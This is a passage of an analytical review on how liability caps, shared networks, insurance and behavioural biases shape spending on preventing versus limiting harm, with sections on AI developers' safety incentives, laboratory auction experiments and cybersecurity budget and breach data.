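With a $50m cap, the company could afford the best plan, under which an accident does $46.4m of harm. But it drops damage limitation because that saves it $0.99m, while its victims bear an average of $2.24m in uncompensated harm. It then spends slightly more on prevention than under the best plan, since an accident now costs it $50m instead of $46.4m. With a $20m cap, an accident costs the company so little that it cuts prevention too, and with a cap of $10m or less it spends nothing on prevention or damage limitation.

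The company with the $50m cap spends $1.24m on prevention, which is more than it would spend under the best plan. But if it leaves the harm at $100m, the best amount for everyone concerned is $2.16m. A regulator who told it to cut prevention without also making it limit damage would therefore make matters worse.

Its accident record would also look good, because accidents are slightly rarer than under the best plan (4.5% compared with 4.6%). But expected harm is $4.47m, compared with $2.15m under the best plan.

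The company spends $1.73m on prevention and nothing on damage limitation when the cap is just below $74.6m, but $1.15m on each when the cap is just above that figure. Two otherwise similar companies with slightly different assets could therefore have very different safety budgets.

These calculations assume that spending on prevention does not reduce what the company can pay its victims. That is reasonable when the law caps liability, but if the limit is the company's own assets, it pays for both from the same funds. Each dollar it spends on prevention is a dollar that victims can't claim after an accident, so they bear part of the cost. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that this can increase spending on prevention but never leads to too much spending on measures that only reduce the size of the harm. In the running example, a company with $50m in assets would spend $1.26m on prevention instead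 of $1.24m. The difference is small because the company gains from the lower payout only if an accident happens, and accidents are rare.

Unlike a cap, a chance of escaping liability altogether leaves the company with a reason to limit damage. If victims can trace the harm to the company only half the time, and it then pays in full, it bears half of any increase in the harm's probability or size. It spends $0.71m on making harm less likely and $0.71m on making it smaller, which is too little but evenly divided. A company that always paid for half the harm would spend the same amounts.

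Larger penalties can backfire for the same reason. Suppose courts doubled the damages owed by the company with the $80m cap. Staying able to pay would cost it at least $6.14m, while giving up on damage limitation would still cost $4.66m, so it would drop damage limitation. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest favour a negligence rule, under which a company that took proper care pays no damages. With a $50m cap, proper care would cost the company $2.31m and carelessness $3.47m, so it would choose the best plan. Under this rule, a cap of $27.4m is enough to make that plan the cheapest, instead of $74.6m. However, the court has to judge both prevention and damage limitation. If it looked only at prevention, a company that spent the right amount on prevention would escape liability even if it bought no lifeboats.

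Real companies have less control over the size of an accident than the model assumes, and they don't know in advance how large it will be. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest accept that the all-or-nothing results would be less sharp in practice.

### Shared prevention and private damage limitation

Firms on the same network can have the opposite problem. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) studies firms that suffer their own losses but depend on each other for prevention. A firm's firewall may help protect its neighbours, but its backups help only the firm itself.

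Each of N identical firms chooses a level of prevention, e, and a level of damage limitation, s, both between 0 and 1. Full prevention costs b and full damage limitation costs c. If nobody does anything, each firm has an expected loss of pL. A firm's total cost is:

pL(1 − s)(1 − H) + be + cs

H is the protection the firm gets from everyone's prevention, including its own. Grossklags and colleagues compare several ways H might depend on what the firms do.

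| Game | What determines a firm's protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The average level of prevention | An attacker tries to slow down a file-sharing network |
| Weakest link | The lowest level | A flood comes over the lowest point of a levee |
| Best shot | The highest level | A document stays public while one server still holds it |
| Weakest target | Whether another firm has a lower level | A spammer takes over the least protected computers |

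Suppose five firms play the total-effort game, each with an expected loss of $10m, and that full prevention costs each firm $3m and full damage limitation $4m. If all five pay for prevention, nobody suffers a loss. But a firm that stops paying lowers the average effort by a fifth, which adds $2m to its expected losses and saves it $3m. Every firm has the same incentive, so none pays for prevention. Each then faces the full $10m loss and pays $4m for damage limitation. The group spends $20m, when full prevention would have cost $15m.

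This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no firm can do better by changing only its own choice. It is more likely in larger groups, because each firm gets back a smaller share of the value of its own prevention. With three firms all paying for prevention, one that stopped would lose $3.33m to save $3m, so universal prevention would last once it had begun. But it might never begin, because a firm paying for prevention alone would bear $9.67m in prevention costs and expected losses, against $4m for damage limitation.

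In the weakest-link game, which researchers have also run in the laboratory, firms facing the same prices can settle on either preventing harm or limiting their own losses. Prevention is worthwhile only if every firm is at least 86% protected. If the others expect one firm to fall below that, they do better to limit their own losses. In a large group, even a small chance that someone will slack is enough to make firms give up on prevention.

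In the best-shot game, only one firm needs to be protected, so the cheapest plan is for one firm to spend $3m and the others nothing. Grossklags and colleagues find no equilibrium with prevention, because identical firms would all start paying together and then all stop. But if one firm paid and the others relied on it, none would have a reason to change, so the difficulty is agreeing which firm pays.

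The weakest-target game produces too much prevention. Suppose an attacker tries only the least protected of the five firms, and that firm's prevention has a chance of stopping the attack. At the same prices, every firm buys full prevention for $3m, because any firm that bought less would become the target, so the group spends $15m. The group could instead spend little more than $4m by leaving one firm unprotected, paying $4m to limit that firm's damage, and having the others buy just enough prevention to avoid being the target.

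Much of the prevention in this game only moves the attack to someone else. A company that runs many computers can avoid this waste by setting up a decoy that holds nothing valuable. To avoid it, independent firms would have to agree on which of them should be the target and compensate that firm.

Grossklags and colleagues also consider a harsher version in which the least protected firm can never stop the attack. Each firm wants to be just above the lowest level of prevention, so no level is stable and in equilibrium the firms choose at random. If full prevention costs $5m and the other figures stay the same, their formulas give average spending per firm of $2.54m on prevention and $0.82m on damage limitation, plus $0.64m in expected losses. The total for the group is $20m, compared with about $4m under the best plan. About one firm in five chooses damage limitation, but in a group of 50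 only about one in 50 would.

In these games, each extra unit of prevention or damage limitation costs as much as the one before, which helps explain why firms often buy all of one and none of the other. Full damage limitation in the games also removes a firm's whole loss, which real backups rarely do. With more realistic costs, most firms would buy some of each, though the incentives would still shift their spending in the same directions.

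### Why the models predict opposite errors

The capped company and the firms in the total-effort game both drop the spending that mainly benefits others. The capped company drops damage limitation because, once the harm exceeds the cap, limiting it helps only the victims, while prevention still protects the company's own $50m. Firms in the total-effort game drop prevention because four-fifths of the benefit goes to the other firms. Each firm bears its own losses, so it gets the whole benefit of limiting them.

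Predicting which error a company will make therefore requires knowing who suffers the loss and whom its prevention protects. A retailer that fears losing its own website has a strong reason to keep backups. A retailer that fears being bankrupted by a leak of customer data has little reason to pay for measures that would make the leak smaller if even the smaller leak would bankrupt it. The retailer may spend too little on prevention if other firms rely on that prevention, or too much if it mainly diverts attackers to other targets.

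A company can also make both errors. Suppose that in the total-effort example the harm falls on customers, and a liability cap leaves each firm bearing only $3m of the $10m in expected harm. Prevention would cost a firm $3m but save it only $0.6m, and full damage limitation would cost $4m but save it only $3m. No firm would spend anything, so customers and firms together would bear $50m of expected harm that $15m spent on prevention could have avoided.

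### AI developers and the companies that use their models

AI developers sell access to their models to companies that build products on them. If a developer makes its model safer, all these companies benefit, so its safety work resembles shared prevention. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

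The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm can add its own safety training before it competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation, and more training makes accidents less frequent. All the safety spending therefore goes to prevention, so the model can show whether companies spend too much or too little on it, but not how they should divide a budget between preventing accidents and limiting their harm.

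A firm's protection depends on k + n^ρ, where k is its own safety data, n is the developer's, and ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data suit the firm's product less well. The firm buys just enough data to reach a target level of protection. Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer uses 900 examples, they are worth 30 of the firm's own, so the firm buys 70. If the developer quadruples its examples to 3,600, they are worth 60, and the firm buys only 40. Protection stays at 100 and rises only once the developer uses more than 10,000 examples.

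The developer tends to invest too little because it keeps only part of what its work is worth to the firms. If it charges a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power and ρ is 0.5, it invests a quarter of what would maximise the combined profits of the developer and the firms. As long as the firms still add their own training, this shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't make their products less safe, since every firm has to pay for work that the developer could have done once. The firms would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each bargains alone.

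The competing firms, however, invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and accidents that halve whenever safety data double, each firm's target is 53% above the level that would be best for the industry.

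Even so, the firms may not be spending too much from society's point of view. Tsoy also calculates the level of safety that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' gains from the products. In the same example, the firms' target is 3% below that level, but if the products are more alike, at 0.8 on the scale, it is 9% above. This measure still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and counting it would raise the best level of safety.

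Tsoy considers a legal minimum for the developer's safety work. The firms would respond by doing less safety work themselves, but total protection would never fall. A very strict minimum could, however, drive the developer out of the market. In the basic model the developer isn't liable for accidents, but Tsoy finds similar results when it is.

The model covers frequent, minor errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. These errors become rarer in a predictable way as training data increase. Customers notice them, so competition rewards the firm that reduces them. It may not reward a firm for making a very rare disaster even rarer, because customers may see no difference.

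### Insurance as a discipline on AI developers

Insurance could in principle restore the incentive that a liability cap removes. Suppose the law required the company with the $50m cap to insure the full harm at a premium equal to the expected harm given its precautions. Prevention and damage limitation would both lower the premium, so the company would choose the best plan. It would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because its costs would rise from $3.47m to $4.46m.

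Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI developers need this kind of discipline. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research. The paper cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies with limited assets take less care, and one which found that compulsory insurance can help.

Trout tests whether AI developers are judgment-proof by asking which of them could pay an unexpected bill of $20bn. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because their investors might have either provided the money or pulled out. Those figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2bn and growing fast, so its ability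 to pay may have changed a good deal since.

Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem among the major developers, but this depends on the size of the bill. Trout chose $20bn because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, but an AI accident could cost more. In the running example, the company chose the best plan only if it could be made to pay about 75% of the harm an accident would do without any safety spending. If the same proportion held for a $500bn disaster, a developer would need to be able to pay about $373bn. Trout also treats the probability and size of harm as a single dimension, so the paper can't show whether developers neglect damage limitation in particular.

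Trout considers other pressures on developers more important. Developers are racing for market share, and OpenAI spent an estimated $5bn or more on research and development in 2024, about 150% of its revenue. A developer whose model makes fewer false statements can win customers, so the race encourages such safety work. It does little to encourage research into rare disasters, which is expensive at the start and produces results that rivals can copy. A serious accident at one developer would also damage the reputation of the others, so each developer bears only part of the reputational damage it risks. Finally, the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

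The evidence for these pressures is indirect. Trout cites press reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence is consistent with too little spending on catastrophic risks, but none of it measures what developers spend or what another dollar would achieve. Trout also asks readers whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave differently if they had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents, and expects readers to answer no. That is an intuition about two people, and it doesn't show how an insurer's demands would affect them.

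When Trout wrote in late 2025, insurers covered AI only in part, and few policies mentioned it explicitly. A developer might have been able to claim under professional errors insurance if its agent put a bug in a customer's code, or under general liability insurance if a product containing its model injured someone. Some cyber policies might have paid if its agent created a security weakness. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the accidents seen by then, but more insurers were adding exclusions for AI.

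Catastrophes were largely uninsured. Policies almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limited the payment for any one error. With a limit of $5m per claim, an insurer would pay $5m in total for a data breach even if it led to 50 lawsuits. A developer was therefore covered for many small accidents, which customers already gave it some reason to avoid, but had little cover for large ones, where Trout thinks its incentives to be careful are weakest.

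Trout proposes compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. This insurer would have reason to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, because it would benefit from fewer accidents at all of them. In the total-effort example, an insurer responsible for all five firms' losses would save $50m by spending $15m on prevention, whereas each firm would get back only $2m of the $3m it spent. American car insurers have similarly funded a joint research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

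Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else pays for their accidents. Trout acknowledges that some insurers have charged too little to win business, and that others have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have very few past losses on which to base its premiums. If it couldn't tell which precautions worked, its premiums would give developers little reason to take them.

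## Laboratory experiments on protection spending

In a laboratory, economists can set the probability and size of a loss, so they can calculate how much a participant should spend on protection. Few companies know these numbers so exactly. In most experiments, participants received money at the start that they could later lose. They often spent too much or too little, but the errors depended more on how likely the loss was and how much insurance cost than on whether the spending went to prevention or damage limitation.

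### Prevention when insurance is available

Attanasi, Concina and colleagues (2019), in *Firm's protection against disasters*, tested whether firms that can buy insurance do less to prevent technological accidents. In each pair of participants, one played an insurer and the other a firm. The insurer offered a contract with a premium and a deductible (the part of a loss that the firm pays itself), such as a premium of 150 units and a deductible of 500. The firm then chose, at the same time, whether to buy the insurance and how to invest in safety measures that made an accident less likely. The 150 participants went through phases in which the probability of a large accident was 10%, 7% or 4%. About half took the phases in rising order of probability and the rest in falling order. A firm could expect to earn about €12.

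Attanasi and colleagues predicted that firms would treat insurance and prevention as substitutes, and the results matched the prediction. This is partly because the insurer set the premium before the firm chose its safety measures, so a safer firm didn't pay less. The experiment did not test premiums that fall when a firm takes precautions, which in theory can lead firms to buy more prevention.

Insurers usually offered only partial cover, although an insurer that cared only about average profit would have done best by offering full cover at a fair price. The results can't show whether firms spent too much or too little on prevention, because Attanasi and colleagues chose the numbers so that a firm that cared only about its average earnings would value safety measures and fair insurance equally.

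### Choosing both kinds of protection on a shared network

In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang let participants buy both prevention and damage limitation. In the weakest-link game, everyone depends on the least protected player. Seven students at the University of California, Berkeley, played in two pairs and one group of three. Each had one slider for prevention and one for damage limitation, and could move them at any time during 150 five-second rounds. Attacks came in about a third of the rounds.

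Full prevention and full damage limitation cost the same. In theory, each of the three groups should have settled on prevention alone or damage limitation alone, but none did. One pair kept changing their settings. The other pair chose high levels of prevention, and few attacks succeeded after round 50, but both players kept paying for a lot of damage limitation that they hardly needed. In the group of three, two players moved towards high damage limitation and low prevention, while the third never adapted to their choices. Some players were reluctant to move one slider without the other.

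A pilot with seven people is too small to show how common these errors are. Grossklags and colleagues also did not tell the players the payoffs, how many others were in their group or what type of game it was. In earlier experiments that offered only prevention, groups usually settled quickly on one outcome. The second slider may have confused the players, or they may have had too little information.

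### Bids to remove a risk

Shogren (1990), in *The Impact of Self-protection and Self-insurance on Individual Response to Risk*, directly compared what people would pay for prevention and for damage limitation. Shogren's longer report, *Valuing Risk in Experimental Markets* (1988), gives the bids. Students at Appalachian State University took part in groups of six. In each auction they started with $10 and would either lose $4 or gain $1. Some groups bid to reduce the probability of the loss to zero, and others to reduce its size to zero. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the protection was worth to them. Thirty students bid for each kind of protection, ten times for real money at each probability of loss.

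The students bid more for prevention than for damage limitation, and Shogren concluded that people care how a risk is reduced as well as by how much. But prevention was also worth more in this experiment. A student who prevented the loss was sure to gain $1, whereas if the bad outcome occurred, a student who had reduced the loss to zero avoided losing $4 but still missed the $1. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996) criticised the design for this reason in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*. The table compares the average bids with what each kind of protection would save on average.

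| Probability of the loss | Average saving from prevention | Average bid for prevention | Average saving from damage limitation | Average bid for damage limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.05 | $0.78 | $0.04 | $0.09 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $2.93 | $0.80 | $2.56 |
| 40% | $2.00 | $3.93 | $1.60 | $3.35 |

At probabilities of 20% and 40%, the students bid two to three times the average saving for both prevention and damage limitation, and the excess was slightly larger for damage limitation. At 1%, they bid about twice the average saving for damage limitation but almost 16 times for prevention. They also bid at 10%, but the report gives inconsistent figures for those bids.

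Ordinary risk aversion explains little of this. Someone with logarithmic utility who counted only the money in the experiment as wealth would pay $1.26 to eliminate a 20% chance of the loss and 7 cents to eliminate a 1% chance.

The gap at 1% is the clearest sign in these experiments that people might make a larger error on one side than the other. However, a few high bids account for part of it, as the median bids were 38 cents for prevention and 7 cents for damage limitation. In a second set of auctions, each student could buy protection alone or together with the group, and Shogren found no significant difference between bids for prevention and for damage limitation. In a bargaining experiment, it also did not matter whether students bargained over the probability of a reward or its size. Shogren concludes that people do not treat probability and size in fundamentally different ways.

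Di Mauro and Maffioletti removed the $1 gain from the design. They gave 82 students at the University of York £10 each and a known chance of losing all of it. Reducing either the probability or the size of the loss to zero now left a student with the full £10, so the two reductions were worth the same. Each student bid in eight auctions, and the experimenters drew one auction at random to play for real money.

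| Probability of the loss | Average loss | Average bid for prevention | Average bid for damage limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £0.30 | £0.61 | £0.66 |
| 20% | £2.00 | £2.50 | £2.55 |
| 50% | £5.00 | £5.17 | £4.34 |
| 80% | £8.00 | £6.37 | £6.50 |

The students paid about twice the average loss to remove a 3% risk but about a fifth less than the average loss to remove an 80% risk. Anyone who dislikes risk should pay at least £8 to avoid an 80% chance of losing £10, so they were underspending on the likely loss. They made both errors about equally for prevention and damage limitation. Statistical tests found somewhat higher bids for prevention when the risk was 3% or 50%, but only two of 12 students who bid for both kinds of protection consistently paid more for prevention.

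The students also bid on risks with vague probabilities, such as between 1% and 5% instead of exactly 3%. On average they bid more when a small probability was vague, but the groups had only 8 to 15 members and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. *Impact Of Outcome Ambiguity On Self‐Insurance And Self‐Protection* describes a similar experiment in which the size of the loss was vague. The vagueness again had only a weak effect, and participants again valued prevention and damage limitation similarly when the numbers were exact.

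### Damage limitation and the price of insurance

Participants in these auctions bought one kind of protection at a time, but Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016), in *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance*, had 117 students and workers in Montreal divide their money between damage limitation and insurance. Each started with 1,000 units and had a 10% chance of losing them all. The first 5 units spent on damage limitation reduced the loss by 90 units, but each further 5 units reduced it by less, and the most it could be reduced was 730. Insurance cost 5, 10 or 15 units for each 100 units of cover, sometimes with a fixed charge of 50. The fair price was 10, the average payout on 100 units of cover. Participants earned about $15 an hour.

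Participants should have spent money on damage limitation for as long as it saved more per unit than insurance did. The best amount to save this way therefore depends only on the price of insurance. In the table, the median for the lowest price covers all participants, and the other two medians cover those who bought both kinds of protection.

| Price of 100 units of insurance | Best amount to save through damage limitation | Median amount saved | Average total protection |
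|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 90 | 609 |
| 10 | 365 | 273 | 600 |
| 15 | 570 | 445 | 584 |

When the price of insurance rose, participants bought less of it and more damage limitation, as theory predicts, but they didn't adjust enough. They bought too much damage limitation when insurance was cheap and too little when it was fairly priced or expensive. Their total protection hardly changed. Pannequin and colleagues suggest that people have a total in mind and divide it between the two, without comparing what the last unit spent on each would save. *Are insurance and self-insurance substitutes?* (2020), the published version of the experiment, also reports that people replace insurance with damage limitation as prices rise.

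Dividing the money badly cost participants little. At the fair price, someone who saved 240 units through damage limitation instead of 365, and bought the other 125 from the insurer, would pay 27.5 units instead of 25. Buying too little protection overall was a more expensive mistake. When insurance cost 5 and had no fixed charge, even someone who didn't mind risk should have covered the whole 1,000 units, but participants covered 632 on average, which lost them about 18 units on average. A participant might reasonably decide that saving 2.5 units wasn't worth the effort of working out how, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people would divide a budget if mistakes were expensive.

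In theory, an insurer does not need to check a customer's damage limitation, because the price of insurance determines how much of it the customer should buy. Brunette, Corcos and colleagues (2020), in *Substituabilité entre assurance et auto-assurance*, found that participants did choose the same amount whether or not the insurer could observe it. Participants still used damage limitation in place of insurance when they knew their risk only vaguely.

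In *What if compulsory insurance triggered self-insurance?* (2025), Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette found that compulsory insurance led people who like risk to spend more on limiting damage and people who dislike risk to spend less. They conclude that governments should require some insurance. Among companies, the effect would depend on which attitude was more common.

### Misjudged probabilities, certainty and prudence

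Misjudging small probabilities could explain why people overpay to remove rare losses. Before any money was at stake, Shogren's students said they would pay an average of $2.73 to prevent the loss when it had a 1% chance of happening, or $1.85 to reduce its size to zero. Over ten auctions for real money, they bid an average of $0.78 to prevent it and $0.09 to reduce its size to zero. Experience lowered the bids, mostly within the first few auctions, but a company that faces a rare disaster can't practise in this way.

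The auctions themselves may have caused some of the overpayment. People often need several rounds to learn how to bid when the winner pays the second-highest price, but Di Mauro and Maffioletti held only one auction for each risk. They accepted this because they mainly wanted to compare bids with each other. This is a good reason to trust the similarity between bids for prevention and damage limitation more than the exact amounts.

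People may also pay extra for certainty. Shogren notes that they will usually pay more to reduce a risk from 10% to zero than from 30% to 20%, although both remove ten percentage points. In both sets of auctions, the protection removed the loss completely, so this preference could have raised all the bids. *How an All-or-Nothing Insurance Behaviour Challenges Economic Policies* reports that people who buy insurance tend to choose full cover. Few safeguards that companies can buy remove a risk altogether, and companies might pay much less for one that only halves it.

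Partial safeguards could also reveal a difference between the two kinds of spending that these auctions hid, because buyers whose prevention fails are worse off than if they had spent nothing. Economists call people "prudent" if they want to hold more in reserve when their future is uncertain, and such people may dislike paying for prevention that might fail. *Prudence and Prevention* compared measures of prudence with people's behaviour outside the laboratory and found that prudent people were less likely to have a flu vaccination. People at high risk, such as those over 60, accounted for this result. The finding is a correlation, and a vaccination differs from a company's safety budget in many ways, but it suggests that low spending on prevention may sometimes reflect a preference rather than a mistake.

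### Applying the results to firms

The stakes in these experiments were small, closer to a student losing £10 than to a company losing $100m and perhaps going bankrupt. The experimenters also supplied the money, and people may take more risks with money they have just been given. Pannequin and colleagues cite evidence that this has little effect on choices about losses, though that evidence also comes from laboratories. *Personalized information and willingness to pay for non-financial risk prevention* describes an experiment on non-financial harm, in which participants could pay to reduce either the probability of electric shocks or the number they would receive.

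Most participants were students. Shogren cites a study in which students answered much like the general public, but this doesn't show that they would behave like managers. In the experiment by Attanasi and colleagues, each "firm" was one person randomly assigned to that role. A real company has engineers who can estimate risks, departments that compete for money, and managers who may leave before an accident happens.

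Shogren's auctions for groups are a little closer to decisions in a company. Six students each offered money to protect the whole group, and the group bought the protection only if the total covered the cost and everyone agreed to the price. When the chance of loss was 1%, the median contribution was 6 cents for both prevention and damage limitation, close to the average saving. Bids for the two kinds of protection did not differ significantly at any probability. Groups may have judged the risk better than individuals did, but the students could also have bid low hoping that others would pay.

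The experimenters usually told participants the probability and size of the loss, whereas a retailer that gives an AI agent access to its customer database has to estimate both. Participants in the auctions also bore their losses in full, so their bids can't show whether a company with limited liability would neglect damage limitation, as the models predict.

Even the tendency to overspend on rare losses may not carry over to real decisions. Shogren observes that people outside the laboratory often refuse protection against rare but severe events, even when the government subsidises it, as with American flood insurance. A manager with many other demands on the budget may treat a 1% risk as if it were zero, whereas a student bidding for protection in an experiment has just read about the risk and has nothing else to spend the money on.

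## Spending and losses in cybersecurity and natural hazards

Companies have paid for protection against hackers for decades, and governments have paid for protection against floods and earthquakes for much longer. Both have kept records of what they spent and lost. These records cover real decisions with high stakes, which the laboratory experiments could not. But nobody assigned the spending at random, and nobody can observe the losses it prevented.

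### How cybersecurity budgets divide

Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) has some of the best data on ordinary companies. The survey sampled 12,462 enterprises with at least ten employees, and 71% responded. Canadian businesses spent C$11.0bn on preventing and detecting cyber incidents in 2023 and C$1.2bn on recovering from them, so about 90% of the money went to prevention and detection. The largest items were salaries (C$3.8bn), software (C$2.9bn) and outside consultants (C$1.9bn).

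Dividing these totals by the approximate number of businesses of each size gives the average per business, including those that spent nothing.

| Size of business | Prevention and detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Small (10 to 49 employees) | C$15,000 | C$2,000 |
| Medium (50 to 249) | C$120,000 | C$10,000 |
| Large (250 or more) | C$960,000 | C$100,000 |

Recovery spending is a poor measure of damage limitation. A company pays for recovery only after an incident, and much of the bill, such as the cost of replacing ruined computers, is part of the harm. Backups and emergency drills limit damage, but a company pays for them in advance and may report them as prevention. Detection, such as monitoring, can help prevent an incident or limit its damage.

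The US government has published a finer breakdown. MeriTalk's *Federal Cyber Spend Up 5 Percent in White House FY2020 Budget* gives the figures, under five headings, for the $7.4bn that the White House requested for cybersecurity outside the Defense Department. The headings come from a National Institute of Standards and Technology framework that many companies also use.

| Function | What it covers | Amount | Share |
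|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Listing systems and data and assessing their risks | $2.25bn | 30% |
| Protect | Access controls, training, secure settings | $2.67bn | 36% |
| Detect | Looking for signs of an intrusion | $0.96bn | 13% |
| Respond | Containing an intrusion | $1.31bn | 18% |
| Recover | Restoring systems and services | $0.21bn | 3% |

Damage limitation gets 21% of this budget if it includes only response and recovery, and 34% if it also includes detection. Spending under the "identify" heading supports both prevention and damage limitation, since an agency needs to know where its data are to protect or restore them.

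This split is several years old, and the total has grown considerably since. GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) puts the civilian total at an estimated $12.5bn for 2026 and a requested $12.2bn for 2027. Requests can differ from spending, as the 2026 estimate is $800m above the original request. The Department of Homeland Security accounts for about a quarter of the 2027 request, partly because it helps protect other agencies. The government's budget is therefore not a good guide to what a typical company spends.

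Surveys of security managers can differ widely from official statistics. CityNews' *Canadian firms say cybersecurity budgets falling short as attacks grow* (2026) reports an online survey by the Canadian Internet Registration Authority (CIRA) of 503 people who make cybersecurity decisions. In the survey, 82% of organisations had cyber insurance, and 75% of those hit by ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until it pays) had paid the ransom. Statistics Canada's figures for 2023 were 22% and 12%. Some of the gap may reflect three years of change, but CIRA did not sample businesses at random, and a business with someone in charge of cybersecurity is more likely to buy insurance.

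### Whether spending makes breaches rarer

Companies that expect more attacks have good reason to spend more on security, so security spending can look useless or even harmful. Suppose a bank faces 100 serious attacks a year and stops 98 of them, while a furniture maker faces 10 and stops 9. The bank has better security but suffers twice as many breaches. Similarly, large businesses in Canada spent far more on prevention than small ones, yet cyber incidents affected 30% of large businesses in 2023, compared with 16% of all businesses.

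Following organisations over time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They found that more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It was more effective in hospitals that built it into their daily work than in those that adopted it mainly for appearances. However, a hospital that expects trouble may buy more technology, and one with better monitoring may discover breaches that another would miss. Both would make the technology look less effective than it is.

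National trends are also hard to interpret. Large Canadian businesses spent an average of C$667,000 on prevention and detection in 2019 and about C$1m in 2021, according to Statistics Canada. The share of all businesses affected by cybersecurity incidents fell from 21% in 2019 to 18% in 2021 and 16% in 2023. More prevention may have made incidents rarer, but the share of businesses that spent anything on prevention or detection also fell, from 61% in 2021 to 56% in 2023.

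Recovery spending meanwhile doubled from about C$600m in 2021 to C$1.2bn in 2023. Statistics Canada suggests that incidents may be getting more severe. Better prevention could raise the average cost of an incident by stopping the minor ones, but it can't explain the doubled total. Companies may have suffered worse incidents, or they may have chosen to spend more on recovering from similar ones, which might even have reduced the harm.

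A company can learn even less from its own record. If its chance of an incident is 10% a year, it has a 59% chance of going five years without one. If it pays to halve the annual risk to 5%, that chance rises to 77%. Five years without an incident are likely either way, so a manager can't tell from them whether the spending worked. Statistics Canada asks businesses only about incidents that affected them, so its figures also leave out attacks that security measures stopped.

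### Detection time and the cost of a breach

The best-known figures on the cost of breaches come from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducts for IBM. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99m, 12% more than the year before. According to CityNews' *Average Canadian data breach costs and detection times are rising* (2026), Ponemon used an online questionnaire to collect information on breaches at 602 organisations worldwide between March 2025 and February 2026, and followed up by telephone with 456 of them.

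Organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average cost of $5.65m for breaches that lasted more than 200 days and $4.32m for shorter ones, which is 24% less.

If speed caused the whole difference of $1.33m, a company with a 10% chance of a long breach each year could save $133,000 a year on average by keeping any breach short. A company with a 1% chance would save only $13,300. A monitoring service that costs $50,000 a year would therefore be worth buying for the first company but not the second. A company can't work out from IBM's study which of the two it is, because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach.

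Speed probably didn't cause the whole difference. A breach that spreads through many systems takes longer to contain and would cost more even with an equally good response. Company size may matter too, since large companies have more systems to search and more customers to lose.

The same problem affects IBM's finding that breaches cost $1.93m less at organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in their security than at those that used none. In Canada, extensive users of AI took 181 days to detect and contain a breach, while organisations without extensive use took 225. Breaches cost extensive users an average of C$5.5m, compared with C$8.91m for companies that did not use AI. Extensive users' costs were 38% lower but their times were only 20% shorter, so they may have had advantages besides speed, such as larger security teams or newer systems. IBM also has an interest in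 the result because it sells security products.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) argues that many organisations use AI too late. Half of the organisations studied used AI agents to hunt for threats or to respond to and contain attacks, but only 18% used them to find and manage weaknesses in their software. These figures count organisations, not money, so they don't show that budgets favour damage limitation. The sample also leaves out every company whose prevention worked well enough to avoid a breach that year.

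### Typical losses and extreme losses

In 2016, the economist Sasha Romanosky argued that most companies had little reason to spend more on security. *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* used a commercial database of more than 12,000 incidents, mostly from 2004 to 2015. A typical incident cost a company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue, roughly what it spent on IT security in a year. But the database relied on public records and gave costs for fewer than 1,000 of the incidents. It would have missed many incidents that companies kept quiet, as well as unreported costs such as lost customers.

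The median data breach in Romanosky's data cost about $170,000, but the mean was nearly $6m because a few breaches were enormous. For a company with a 10% chance of a breach each year, the expected annual loss is $17,000 using the median and almost $600,000 using the mean. The mean is the right one to use, provided the company is as exposed to enormous losses as the others in the data.

More recent Canadian data also suggest that most losses are small. Cybersecurity incidents affected about 33,000 businesses in 2023, and these businesses spent an average of about C$37,000 on recovery. Of the businesses that paid a ransom, 84% paid less than C$10,000, but 4% paid more than C$500,000. The top 4% therefore paid more than twice as much in total as the bottom 84%.

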